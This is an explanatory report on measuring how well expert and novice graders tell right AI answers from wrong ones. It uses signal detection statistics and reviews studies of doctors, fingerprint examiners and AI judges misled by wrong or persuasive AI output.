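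*Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller gap between experts and novices reading hip X-rays. The experts were radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, who see hip fractures in their daily work, and the novices were doctors in other specialties and medical students. When most hips in the image set were broken, d′ was 1.68 for the experts and 1.29 for the novices; when few were broken, it was 1.63 and 1.32. Neither group was stricter overall, although their thresholds moved in opposite directions when fractures became rare. The gap was probably small partly because the novices had medical training. The researchers also excluded everyone who scored below 60%, which may have removed the weakest novices.

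Fingerprint examiners discriminate better than novices and are less ready to say "same". Robson and colleagues tested 44 examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education on pairs of prints from real cases, chosen because they were very hard to tell apart. The examiners said "same" for 77% of the pairs from the same finger, and the novices for 70%. For pairs from different fingers, the examiners wrongly said "same" 12% of the time and the novices 52%. The published counts give a d′ of 1.92 for the examiners and 0.48 for the novices, and a c of +0.22 for the examiners and −0.29 for the novices.

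We can also use the formulas in reverse to see how much each difference contributed. If the examiners had kept their discrimination but used the novices' threshold, they would have accepted about 25% of the false matches. Better discrimination alone therefore accounts for the fall from 52% to 25%, and the stricter threshold accounts for the rest of the fall, to 12%. If the novices had used the examiners' threshold with no improvement in discrimination, they would have accepted about 32% of the false matches, but only 51% of the true ones.

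Some measures of strictness rise automatically with discrimination, so a finding that experts are stricter should be interpreted carefully. In *Holistic processing of fingerprints by expert forensic examiners* (Vogelsang, Palmeri and Busey, 2017), examiners and novices saw an artificial print for less than a second and then judged whether half of another print matched it. The examiners had a higher d′ and appeared stricter, but the researchers had calculated the threshold from the false-alarm rate alone, which measures it from the peak of the "different" curve instead of from the midpoint. On that measure, two people with a c of 0 will differ if one of them discriminates better. Another measure, log β, which equals c multiplied by d′ under the standard model, showed no effect of expertise. A second experiment, with upside-down prints, found no difference in threshold, and the examiners' advantage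 in d′ was too small to be statistically clear.

The result from Robson and colleagues holds despite this objection, since c measured from the midpoint still differs between their groups. But strictness may be a habit of fingerprint examiners in particular. Robson and colleagues cite evidence that firearms examiners lean towards declaring a match. A wrong match can help convict an innocent person, which could explain why fingerprint examiners are cautious, but it doesn't explain why firearms examiners aren't. So there is little reason to assume that a pharmacist or a lawyer will grade strictly just because they are an expert.

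Judging an AI's answer may also draw on different skills from solving the problem alone. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. In the five datasets where people could be divided by how well they did without AI, the researchers found no systematic difference in d′ or c between high and low performers. This gives some reason not to assume that good doctors are good graders, but the evidence is weak because skilled and unskilled people disagree with an AI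 on different cases, so the two groups were not weighing the same advice.

### When the formulas mislead, and when to use a ROC curve

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread, which is doubtful for AI answers. Wrong answers range from absurd to almost right, so impressions of them may well vary more than impressions of right answers.

Suppose the right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A grader with a threshold at 0 accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the formula gives a d′ of about 1.0. If the same grader raises the threshold to 1, the rates become 50% and 25%, and d′ drops to 0.67. The lower d′ makes the grader seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the grader has only become stricter.

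Pooling several graders' judgments can also distort d′. If two graders each have a d′ of 1, but one is very lenient (c = −1) and the other very strict (c = +1), together they accept 62% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, for a pooled d′ of about 0.62. The figures above for EduPanel and the fingerprint examiners come from pooled rates, so they are probably somewhat low. With enough answers per grader, calculating d′ for each person and then averaging is better.

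Perfect scores cause a different problem. If a grader catches every wrong answer, A_wrong is 0 and its z is minus infinity. A common correction replaces 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of wrong answers, and lowers rates of 100% in the matching way. A grader who accepts 90% of right answers and catches all of 20 wrong ones then has a d′ of 3.24. If the same grader catches all of 50 wrong answers, d′ is 3.61, so the score depends partly on how many wrong answers the test includes.

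When everyone accepts nearly all the right answers, d′ and c also no longer measure separate things. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the hit rate stayed near its maximum, so only the false-alarm rate could vary. A model that rarely said yes to the wrong items therefore got a high d′ whether it was discriminating well or just being cautious. To keep the two measures separate, a test needs to mix planted errors with right answers that some graders will doubt.

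Many grading forms also have a "can't tell" option, but the theory requires a yes or a no. Robson and colleagues discuss a handwriting study in which professional examiners were right about 73% of the samples, wrong about 4% and undecided about the rest. Novices were right about 80% and wrong about 12%. The novices did better if undecided answers count as failures, and the examiners did better if only wrong answers count. The researchers suggest requiring everyone to choose, then asking separately whether the evidence was good enough to decide.

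Some of these difficulties shrink if graders rate how confident they are that an answer is right, say from 1 to 12, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. An analyst can then plot A_right against A_wrong for every possible cut-off, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings separate right from wrong answers no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

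The AUC requires no assumption about the shape or spread of the curves, so it is the better choice when graders give ratings and the equal-spread assumption is in doubt. In the EduPanel experiment the AUC was 0.77, close to the 0.79 that a d′ of 1.13 would imply under the standard model. In simulations by Robson and colleagues, however, the AUC rose slightly as experts became more cautious, while d′ changed less. The AUC also leaves out the threshold, so a developer who trains a model on accept and reject labels needs the two acceptance rates as well, because those labels are decisions made at one particular threshold.

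### What a surface cue can do to d′ and c

A surface cue's effect on the statistics depends on which answers have it. Consider the expert who accepts 70% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and suppose polished wording raises their impression of an answer by 0.4 standard deviations.

If every answer is polished, the expert accepts 82% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones. Discrimination (d′) is still 1.20, but c falls from 0.08 to −0.32. If only the wrong answers are polished, the expert accepts 70% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones, so d′ falls to 0.80 and c to −0.12. The false acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so only the acceptance rate for right answers distinguishes them. The lower c in the first case doesn't necessarily mean the expert decided to be lenient, because the formulas can't distinguish a grader who lowers their standard from one to whom every answer looks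 better.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that AI judges show an effect close to the first case. They gave 14 models questions about images, each with a proposed answer, and sometimes added a plausible explanation. With an ordinary explanation attached, the models caught an average of 30% of wrong answers, compared with 42% without one, but they also rejected fewer right answers. The average threshold fell by 0.39, with no clear change in d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change. Generic text that only looked like an explanation made the models slightly stricter.

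An explanation can affect both d′ and c when the graders are human. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that most of the graduates could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows d′ and c for four of the five groups, calculated from the published results.

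| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Answer with an argument in its favour | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Answer with the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The d′ figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the model's full reasoning did at least as well. The two-sided arguments stand out because they left people's readiness to accept an answer unchanged, while the other two explanations increased it. With about 200 judgements per group, each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so even the improvement over seeing the answer alone could be due to chance.

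The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. Warning graders that some answers are wrong may only make them stricter, as the warning in the overclaiming study suggested. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models judging misinformation. Most of the interventions it tested, including warnings, raised c more than they improved discrimination, although a bare warning helped one of the three models discriminate. Training can improve discrimination itself. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to spot AI-generated images from 50 generated examples and only 7 real ones. That imbalance might have taught them to call everything fake, but their d′ rose by 0.36 and their threshold did not shift significantly.

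Calculating d′ separately for each kind of wrong answer can reveal substitution. In the earlier invented example, experts and novices have the same overall d′, 0.59. On wrong replies in plain, reassuring language, however, d′ is 1.37 for the experts and 0 for the novices. On wrong replies that argue from drug classes, it is −0.44 for the experts and 1.09 for the novices.

A negative d′ means that graders accept wrong answers more often than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones, a d′ of about −0.33. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the result is weak evidence about people's ability in general. But it does show that graders can do worse than chance when wrong answers match what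 people already believe.

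## Setting up a fair comparison of experts and novices

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the researcher knows which answers are right. If the answer key contains a mistake, noticing it lowers a grader's d′. Researchers therefore have to make sure the key is correct before they compare experts with novices.

### Where the correct labels come from

The easiest way to make a key is to ask several specialists and use the answer they agree on. This is risky when the graders are the same kind of specialist, because any mistake the two groups share counts as correct. Suppose most pharmacists believed that all macrolides are safe with simvastatin. A panel of pharmacists would mark the clarithromycin reply as right, and the data would not show the graders' mistake. The same could have happened with EduPanel, where all 12 teachers accepted a false account of when DNA is copied. One of Dong and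 colleagues' alternative keys was an average of those teachers' own ratings, which would have treated the false account as essentially correct.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested how well people recognise blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Three specialists in blood pathology had labelled the 748 images, but all three agreed on only 547. The researchers also used the images the specialists disagreed on, so for more than a quarter of the set, a "correct" response was one that matched the divided panel's overall judgement.

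It is better to use facts that don't depend on the profession's opinion. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) photographed people whose identities they knew, then asked participants whether a face matched an ID card. For AI answers, a researcher can run the code, look up the citation, check the proof by computer, or use measurements of simvastatin in patients who also took clarithromycin.

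Planting errors in correct answers also works, if somebody checks both the original answer and the planted error. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that language models inserted into scientific papers, a manual check of 58 errors found one that readers could not have identified from the paper alone. GPT-5's errors were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so a study that uses only one source of errors may measure how well graders find errors from that source rather than errors in general.

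The planted errors should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

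### Right answers and matched pairs

The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 errors, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so nobody can tell how many sound passages it also flagged. Leaving out correct answers can hide the main effect of a cue. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models that were checking compliance work, some of which came with an elaborate record of the steps taken. The records made some of the models reject correct work but did not make the models miss more errors, so a test with only faulty work would not have shown the effect.

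Right and wrong answers also need to be alike in other respects. If the wrong answers are longer or concern rarer drugs, a grader may be reacting to those differences rather than the error. Matched pairs solve this problem because the two versions of an answer are identical except for the error.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence. A model's both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which it flagged the erroneous note and cleared the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would give 25%. A model that flags every note scores 0%, although its F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are justified, would be 0.67. Thirteen of the 15 models, all open models of small or moderate size, averaged below 25%.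 One of them flagged 94% of the erroneous notes but cleared only 7% of the correct ones.

The models judged each note separately, but human graders who saw both versions would remember the first and notice the changed sentence. Each grader should therefore see only one version of each answer, with half the graders getting the right version and half the wrong one. Weatherford and colleagues did this in the condition where half the IDs were fake, using the same faces as matches for some participants and mismatches for others. With this design, researchers can't calculate a both-correct rate for each grader, but they can still compare how often the group accepts each version.

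Experts and novices should also see the same answers. For each fingerprint examiner, Robson and colleagues drew 24 pairs of prints at random from a pool of 48, then gave the same 24 to a matched novice. Neither group got an easier set, and the results covered more pairs than if everyone had seen the same 24.

### How common the errors are

Using an equal mix of right and wrong answers is the most efficient way to measure how well graders tell them apart. In real grading, however, perhaps one answer in ten is wrong, and people behave differently when what they are looking for is rare.

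Lyu and colleagues showed images of blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Half of the cells were blasts at first, and later 20% were. When participants got feedback after each image, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast once blasts were rare, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. If grading works the same way, both expert and novice graders will miss a larger share of errors once they learn that errors are rare.

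Professionals who reviewed over 1,000 blood smears a year shifted their threshold, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500, so more practice did not clearly help, though each group had only nine people. Professionals who started without feedback were reluctant to report blasts from the outset, while comparable novices were close to neutral. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have brought this caution from work, where blasts are uncommon. A grading study should therefore tell both experts and novices how many answers are wrong. Otherwise, a difference in thresholds may only reflect different guesses about the error rate.

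The ID study found even less benefit from experience. Fakes made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the cards. When they were rare, people accepted more of them, and professionals did so as often as the public. The first experiment is weak evidence, since it spread 24 professionals over nine conditions. The third had 1,462 participants, more than a third of them bar staff, police officers, security guards and similar professionals. Neither years of experience nor days of training predicted how many fakes the professionals accepted. One likely reason is that people who check IDs seldom find out about the impostors they let in, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

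A majority vote may not help either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of the cells were blasts. Majority votes of seven students missed more, because adding votes makes a group less accurate when most of its members are wrong.

Epping and colleagues then tried a remedy with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but the researchers varied the share of blasts among the test images that came with feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Image classifiers trained on the resulting labels also missed fewer blasts.

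A sensible study would first measure how well experts and novices tell right answers from wrong ones when given equal numbers of each, then repeat the test at the error rate expected in practice. The second test would show whether experts keep their advantage when errors are rare.

### Separating the cue from the error

To find out whether a cue misleads people, researchers have to add it to right answers as well as wrong ones. The table shows four versions of an answer to the simvastatin question. The cue is the naming of two drug classes, which is accurate in both columns and doesn't bear on whether the advice is correct.

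| Advice | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No. You must not take simvastatin with clarithromycin. | No. Simvastatin is a statin and clarithromycin is a macrolide antibiotic, and you must not take them together. |
| Wrong | Yes. You can take simvastatin with clarithromycin. | Yes. Simvastatin is a statin and clarithromycin is a macrolide antibiotic, and you can take them together. |

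The original clarithromycin reply would be a poor choice here because it also makes a false claim about an enzyme. That claim gives pharmacists a second error to catch, so it is more than a surface cue.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) similarly separated a cue from the content in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed education experts identical student work with an inaccurate score, and randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient independently of the label.

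The answers should also come from inside, near and outside each expert's speciality. A cardiologist and a dermatologist might each grade answers about heart drugs, kidney drugs and skin conditions, so that each serves as the novice in the other's speciality. If cardiologists did better than dermatologists on heart drugs and worse on skin conditions, the reason would have to be their knowledge of the field, since general intelligence or a doctor's caution would affect both subjects. The kidney questions test cardiologists on a subject near their own, where they know much of the vocabulary but fewer of the facts.

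### Why substitution is an interaction

The main effect of expertise is the average difference between experts and novices across all wrong answers. Under substitution, this difference can be zero, as in the invented example from the first section.

The test for substitution is whether the cue affects experts differently from novices, which statisticians call an interaction. In that example, switching from plain to class-based wrong replies raises acceptance from 30% to 90% among experts and lowers it from 80% to 40% among novices. The interaction is the difference between these changes of +60 and −40 percentage points, or 100 points.

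An interaction alone doesn't show substitution, because protection can produce one too. Under protection, the experts in the same example accepted 50% of the plain wrong replies and 30% of the class-based ones. Their acceptance fell by 20 points and the novices' by 40, so there is an interaction of 20 points even though the experts accepted fewer errors of both kinds. Substitution also requires experts to accept more of the class-based errors than novices do.

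Comparing percentages can create an interaction even when a cue affects experts and novices equally. If the cue improves everyone's impression of an answer by half a standard deviation, a group that accepted 50% of answers will accept 69%, but a group that accepted 90% will accept only 96%. Analysts should therefore repeat the test after converting the percentages to z-scores. A true reversal, in which experts are better than novices on one kind of error and worse on the other, will show up on either scale.

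### How many graders a study needs

Suppose novices catch 44% of planted errors, as the teachers in the EduPanel experiment did, and the researchers expect experts to catch 60%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference really is that large. The number of judgements of wrong answers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.44 × 0.56 + 0.60 × 0.40] ÷ (0.60 − 0.44)² ≈ 149

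The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

The formula treats the judgements as independent, but ten judgements by one grader are not, because a careful grader will catch more errors than a careless one. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between graders. If it is 0.2 and each grader judges ten wrong answers, the researchers have to multiply the formula's sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. That gives about 417 judgements, or 42 graders, per group. Doubling the wrong answers to 20 per grader would reduce this only to 36 graders, and adding more answers could never reduce it below 30. Each grader also needs a similar number of right answers to judge.

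Detecting an interaction of 16 points takes roughly four times the total sample needed to detect a simple difference of that size. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the random error of four catch rates instead of two, and with the same total sample, each rate is based on half as many judgements. If each grader judges only one kind of wrong answer, the study needs about 336 graders instead of 84.

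If every grader judges both kinds of wrong answer, the study needs far fewer graders, because differences in their general carefulness cancel out. With five wrong answers of each kind per grader, about 48 experts and 48 novices would be enough if everyone within a group reacted to the cue in the same way. Reactions probably vary, so a real study should recruit more.

Smaller interactions require much larger samples. The figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect, and halving an effect quadruples the required sample again. According to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, the expected size of an interaction depends on its shape. A cue that completely reverses the experts' advantage is therefore much easier to detect than one that only narrows it.

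### Faults to look for in published studies

Besides a doubtful answer key, several faults can make a comparison misleading or leave nothing to compare:

- There is no novice group. Robson and colleagues describe fingerprint proficiency tests on which professionals did exceptionally well, until it emerged that people with no experience could also solve many of the cases.
- There are no right answers. Every score that Goulas and colleagues showed was wrong on purpose, so an expert who distrusted all scores would have looked perceptive.
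- There are few items. In simulations by Robson and colleagues, making three of 24 items easy in one of two tests usually produced a significant difference between equally skilled groups.
- Years of service stand in for expertise. The ID checkers show how little these can mean, and a test of knowledge is better.
- The groups get different treatment. Lyu and colleagues trained their novices until they got 80% right and watched them over Zoom, but did neither with the professionals. Weatherford and colleagues paid professionals at least $20 and most of the public $6.
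- The researchers infer an interaction from two separate tests. If a cue significantly affects experts (p = .03) but not novices (p = .08), the two effects may still be the same size. The statistics blog Data Colada calls this mistake very common. The researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

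## Comparisons in medicine: wrong advice given to specialists and non-specialists

Several medical studies have given doctors advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. Usually a doctor sees an image with a suggested diagnosis, often labelled as coming from an AI system, and then makes their own diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. If knowing a field protects graders from being misled, specialists should be less prone to this bias than other doctors.

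### Radiologists and other doctors with the same X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 265 doctors in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 had trained in internal or emergency medicine. The non-radiologists often look at chest X-rays too, but have less training and practice in reading them.

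Each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and a piece of diagnostic advice. Every doctor received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two, chosen at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The doctors rated the quality of the advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

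The radiologists' ratings separated good advice from bad much more clearly than the other doctors' ratings did. In the statistical model, wrong advice lowered the rating by 1.00 among radiologists and by 0.40 among the other doctors. This is encouraging for anyone who hires expert graders, because graders produce ratings. The radiologists' diagnostic accuracy looks less encouraging, since it was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, similar to the 38-point difference among the other doctors.

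The size of these drops mainly measures how far people rely on advice, so the similar drops mean that the two groups relied on it to a similar extent. They don't show that the radiologists' knowledge didn't help them decide. A doctor who copied every suggestion would be right whenever the advice was right and wrong whenever it was wrong, a drop of 100 points. A doctor who ignored all advice would show no drop, however good or bad they were at diagnosis.

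The table gives each group's accuracy with right and wrong advice, and d′ and c calculated from the published results. A correct diagnosis after right advice counts as accepting the advice, as does an incorrect diagnosis after wrong advice.

| Doctors | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 1.32 | −0.65 |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 75% | 38% | 0.37 | −0.50 |

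On these figures, the radiologists discriminated far better than the other doctors and were no stricter. We would expect this if expertise protects against wrong advice, and it agrees with the signal detection studies of blood cells and hip X-rays. The protection was far from complete, since the radiologists still got half of the wrong-advice cases wrong. Some would presumably have misread those X-rays without advice, but the experiment can't show how many because no group worked unaided.

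Gaube and colleagues also counted the doctors who gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases where the advice was wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Two cases are too few to show that the doctors who missed both are gullible people whom an employer should screen out. If all the radiologists had been equally likely to go wrong, about 25% would have missed both cases by chance, and the same calculation for the other doctors gives about 39%. The observed shares are only slightly higher. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would follow wrong advice, as we would expect if chance played a large part.

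To get two of the eight cases right, a doctor had to know that people reading chest X-rays often miss disease behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs. In both cases, doctors were much more accurate when given right advice than when given wrong advice. This makes sense, because a doctor who doesn't check those places has no findings of their own to compare with the advice. These weaknesses are common to X-ray readers in general, so the result does not show that radiologists did worse than other doctors on these cases. It does suggest that a test of expert graders could include some planted errors of the kind their profession is known to miss.

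### Doubting advice and following it anyway

The radiologists rated the wrong advice lower but still gave a wrong diagnosis half the time. One likely reason is that a radiologist could doubt the advice and lower its rating without having a better diagnosis to offer. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice also anchored the doctors, who then looked for features that agreed with it. Both groups were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so they seem to have had some sense that they might be mistaken.

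Similarly, radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI system, but the label made no clear difference to their diagnoses. Asking these radiologists how much they trusted AI would therefore have revealed little about how they used its suggestions.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) examines this gap more directly. In a simulation, residents (doctors still training in their speciality) assessed breast images with the help of risk estimates from a language model. When the estimate was wrong, residents who had put the image in the correct category still changed their plan for the patient to match the estimate in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of assessments.

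Fear of blame may contribute. In the brain-scan study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. One participant added that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing.

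Someone grading a chatbot's answer has no patient to treat and little reason to fear a lawsuit. Experts' grades may therefore reflect their knowledge better than their clinical decisions do, although this is an inference from clinical tasks. If the inference is right, a grading form should let experts record doubts about an answer without supplying the correct one. A form that asks them to edit the answer, and treats an unedited answer as approved, would fail to record some of those doubts.

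### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

Gaube and colleagues compared specialities, but most other studies compare people in the same field with different amounts of experience. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

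When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference. The inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80%, 81% and 82% of the mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, they did so for 20%, 25% and 45%. If every wrong category counts as following the suggestion, the inexperienced group followed correct and incorrect suggestions equally often, about 80% of the time, so its d′ is about 0. The very experienced group's d′ is about 0.8.

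Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the inexperienced readers had read mammograms for an average of five months, while RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* puts the average for the most experienced group at over 15 years. More than a decade of additional practice roughly doubled the chance of being right when the system was wrong, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right in those cases. The inexperienced readers were especially prone to accept a category that was too high. Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias at 4.0 for them, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

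Like Gaube's, this experiment did not test how participants read the images without advice. The very experienced radiologists may have resisted the wrong suggestions, or they may have found those 12 mammograms easier than the less experienced radiologists did. Three studies from 2025 help to separate the two explanations, because the same people judged images with and without AI.

Kim and colleagues asked nine radiologists to check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The radiologists read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

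Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to make a diagnosis from each of 21 eardrum photographs. They went through the whole set unaided, then again with invented AI probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three photographs.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 students. Each participant saw three of 21 examinations of arms or hands. The AI was a real system, and it was right about only 12 of the 21.

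The table shows how each group did on the images the AI got wrong. For the brain scans, the figures are the share of the AI's false findings that readers rated as certainly not an aneurysm.

| Study | Group | Without AI | With wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Under a year of neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| | Board-certified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| | Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |
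| Hedman and colleagues | Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| | Doctors, up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| | Doctors, 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| | Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Student radiographers | 59% | 49% |
| | Qualified radiographers | 69% | 64% |

The clearest sign that specialists resist wrong advice comes from the brain scans. Without AI, all three groups dismissed about the same share of the harmless spots. With AI, the beginners dismissed far fewer, the board-certified radiologists somewhat fewer, and the neuroradiologists as many as before. The beginners also ordered more follow-up scans for these spots, 21 instead of 9. But each group had only three people, so one unusually resistant neuroradiologist could account for much of the result.

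The same software helped the beginners find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. The two more experienced groups already found nearly all of them unaided. Telling beginners to distrust the AI might therefore have done them more harm than good.

The ear study suggests otherwise. The most experienced doctors did best with wrong AI advice, but they had also done best without AI. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, and the students' fell by 18. In z-scores, the falls are 0.51 and 0.57, which are nearly the same. So experience mostly gave these doctors higher accuracy to begin with, and wrong advice lowered it about as much as it lowered everyone else's.

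Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced doctors were not misled. They base this on a measure of automation bias, which was 0.9 for that group and 1.4 for the students. Values above 1 are supposed to mean that the AI misled people. For cases where a person's first diagnosis was right and the AI suggested a wrong one, the measure is the number of correct diagnoses people abandoned divided by the number they kept. The most experienced doctors therefore abandoned about 47% of their correct diagnoses in these cases, and the students about 58%. The wrong suggestions misled the most experienced doctors less often than the students, but still nearly half the time.

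A fairer comparison also includes cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. By the same arithmetic, the most experienced doctors switched to a right diagnosis in about 60% of these cases and the students in about 48%. The experienced doctors therefore changed their minds more often when they should have than when they shouldn't have (60% against 47%), while the students did the opposite (48% against 58%). This suggests that experience helped the doctors judge the suggestions. However, all the figures for wrong suggestions come from only three photographs, which people had found unusually hard even without AI.

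In the radiographer study, wrong AI advice lowered the students' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by about 4. Correct advice raised accuracy by 13 points for the students and 15 for the radiographers. The radiographers also reported changing their minds less often, after 19% of the AI's diagnoses compared with 33% for the students. A smaller loss from wrong advice, without a smaller gain from correct advice, is what we would expect if expertise protected people from bad advice. But the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, and about 43% of the participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

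The damage here was also much smaller than in the mammography experiment, possibly because this AI was wrong so often that people noticed. Average trust in it fell by the same amount in both groups, from around 4 out of 5 at the start to just over 3 at the end. Graders who check a model that is nearly always right won't get that warning.

All these studies concern wrong suggestions by the AI, but it can also fail to point something out. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which the typical radiologist detected 71% of cancers normally but only 39% when the AI had missed them. The radiologists looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), covering eye-tracking work by Taib and colleagues, reports that false alarms did comparatively little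 harm. A grader reading a smooth answer that omits a crucial warning is in a similar position, because nothing on the page draws attention to the omission.

Showing which areas of an image influenced the AI's output may help less experienced readers most. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), wrong AI output swayed junior readers in 41.7% of cases without a heatmap of those areas and 20.0% with one. With the heatmap, senior readers still went wrong in about one case in six, so the two groups were nearly level. Some of the apparent advantage of experience may therefore depend on how much junior readers can check.

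### Doctors checking what a language model writes

Reading images is only partly like grading text. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can check it against the X-ray, but a pharmacist who doubts the clarithromycin reply can't verify it by rereading and has to remember the fact about the enzyme or look it up. The suggestion in an image study is also usually a label or a mark on the picture, without fluent prose, technical vocabulary or citations. These studies therefore test whether doctors defer to a suggestion, but provide very little evidence about most of the surface cues in a chatbot's answer.

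Experiments with written answers come closer to grading, but few compare levels of expertise. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, for each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the problem. Only one physician fixed all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

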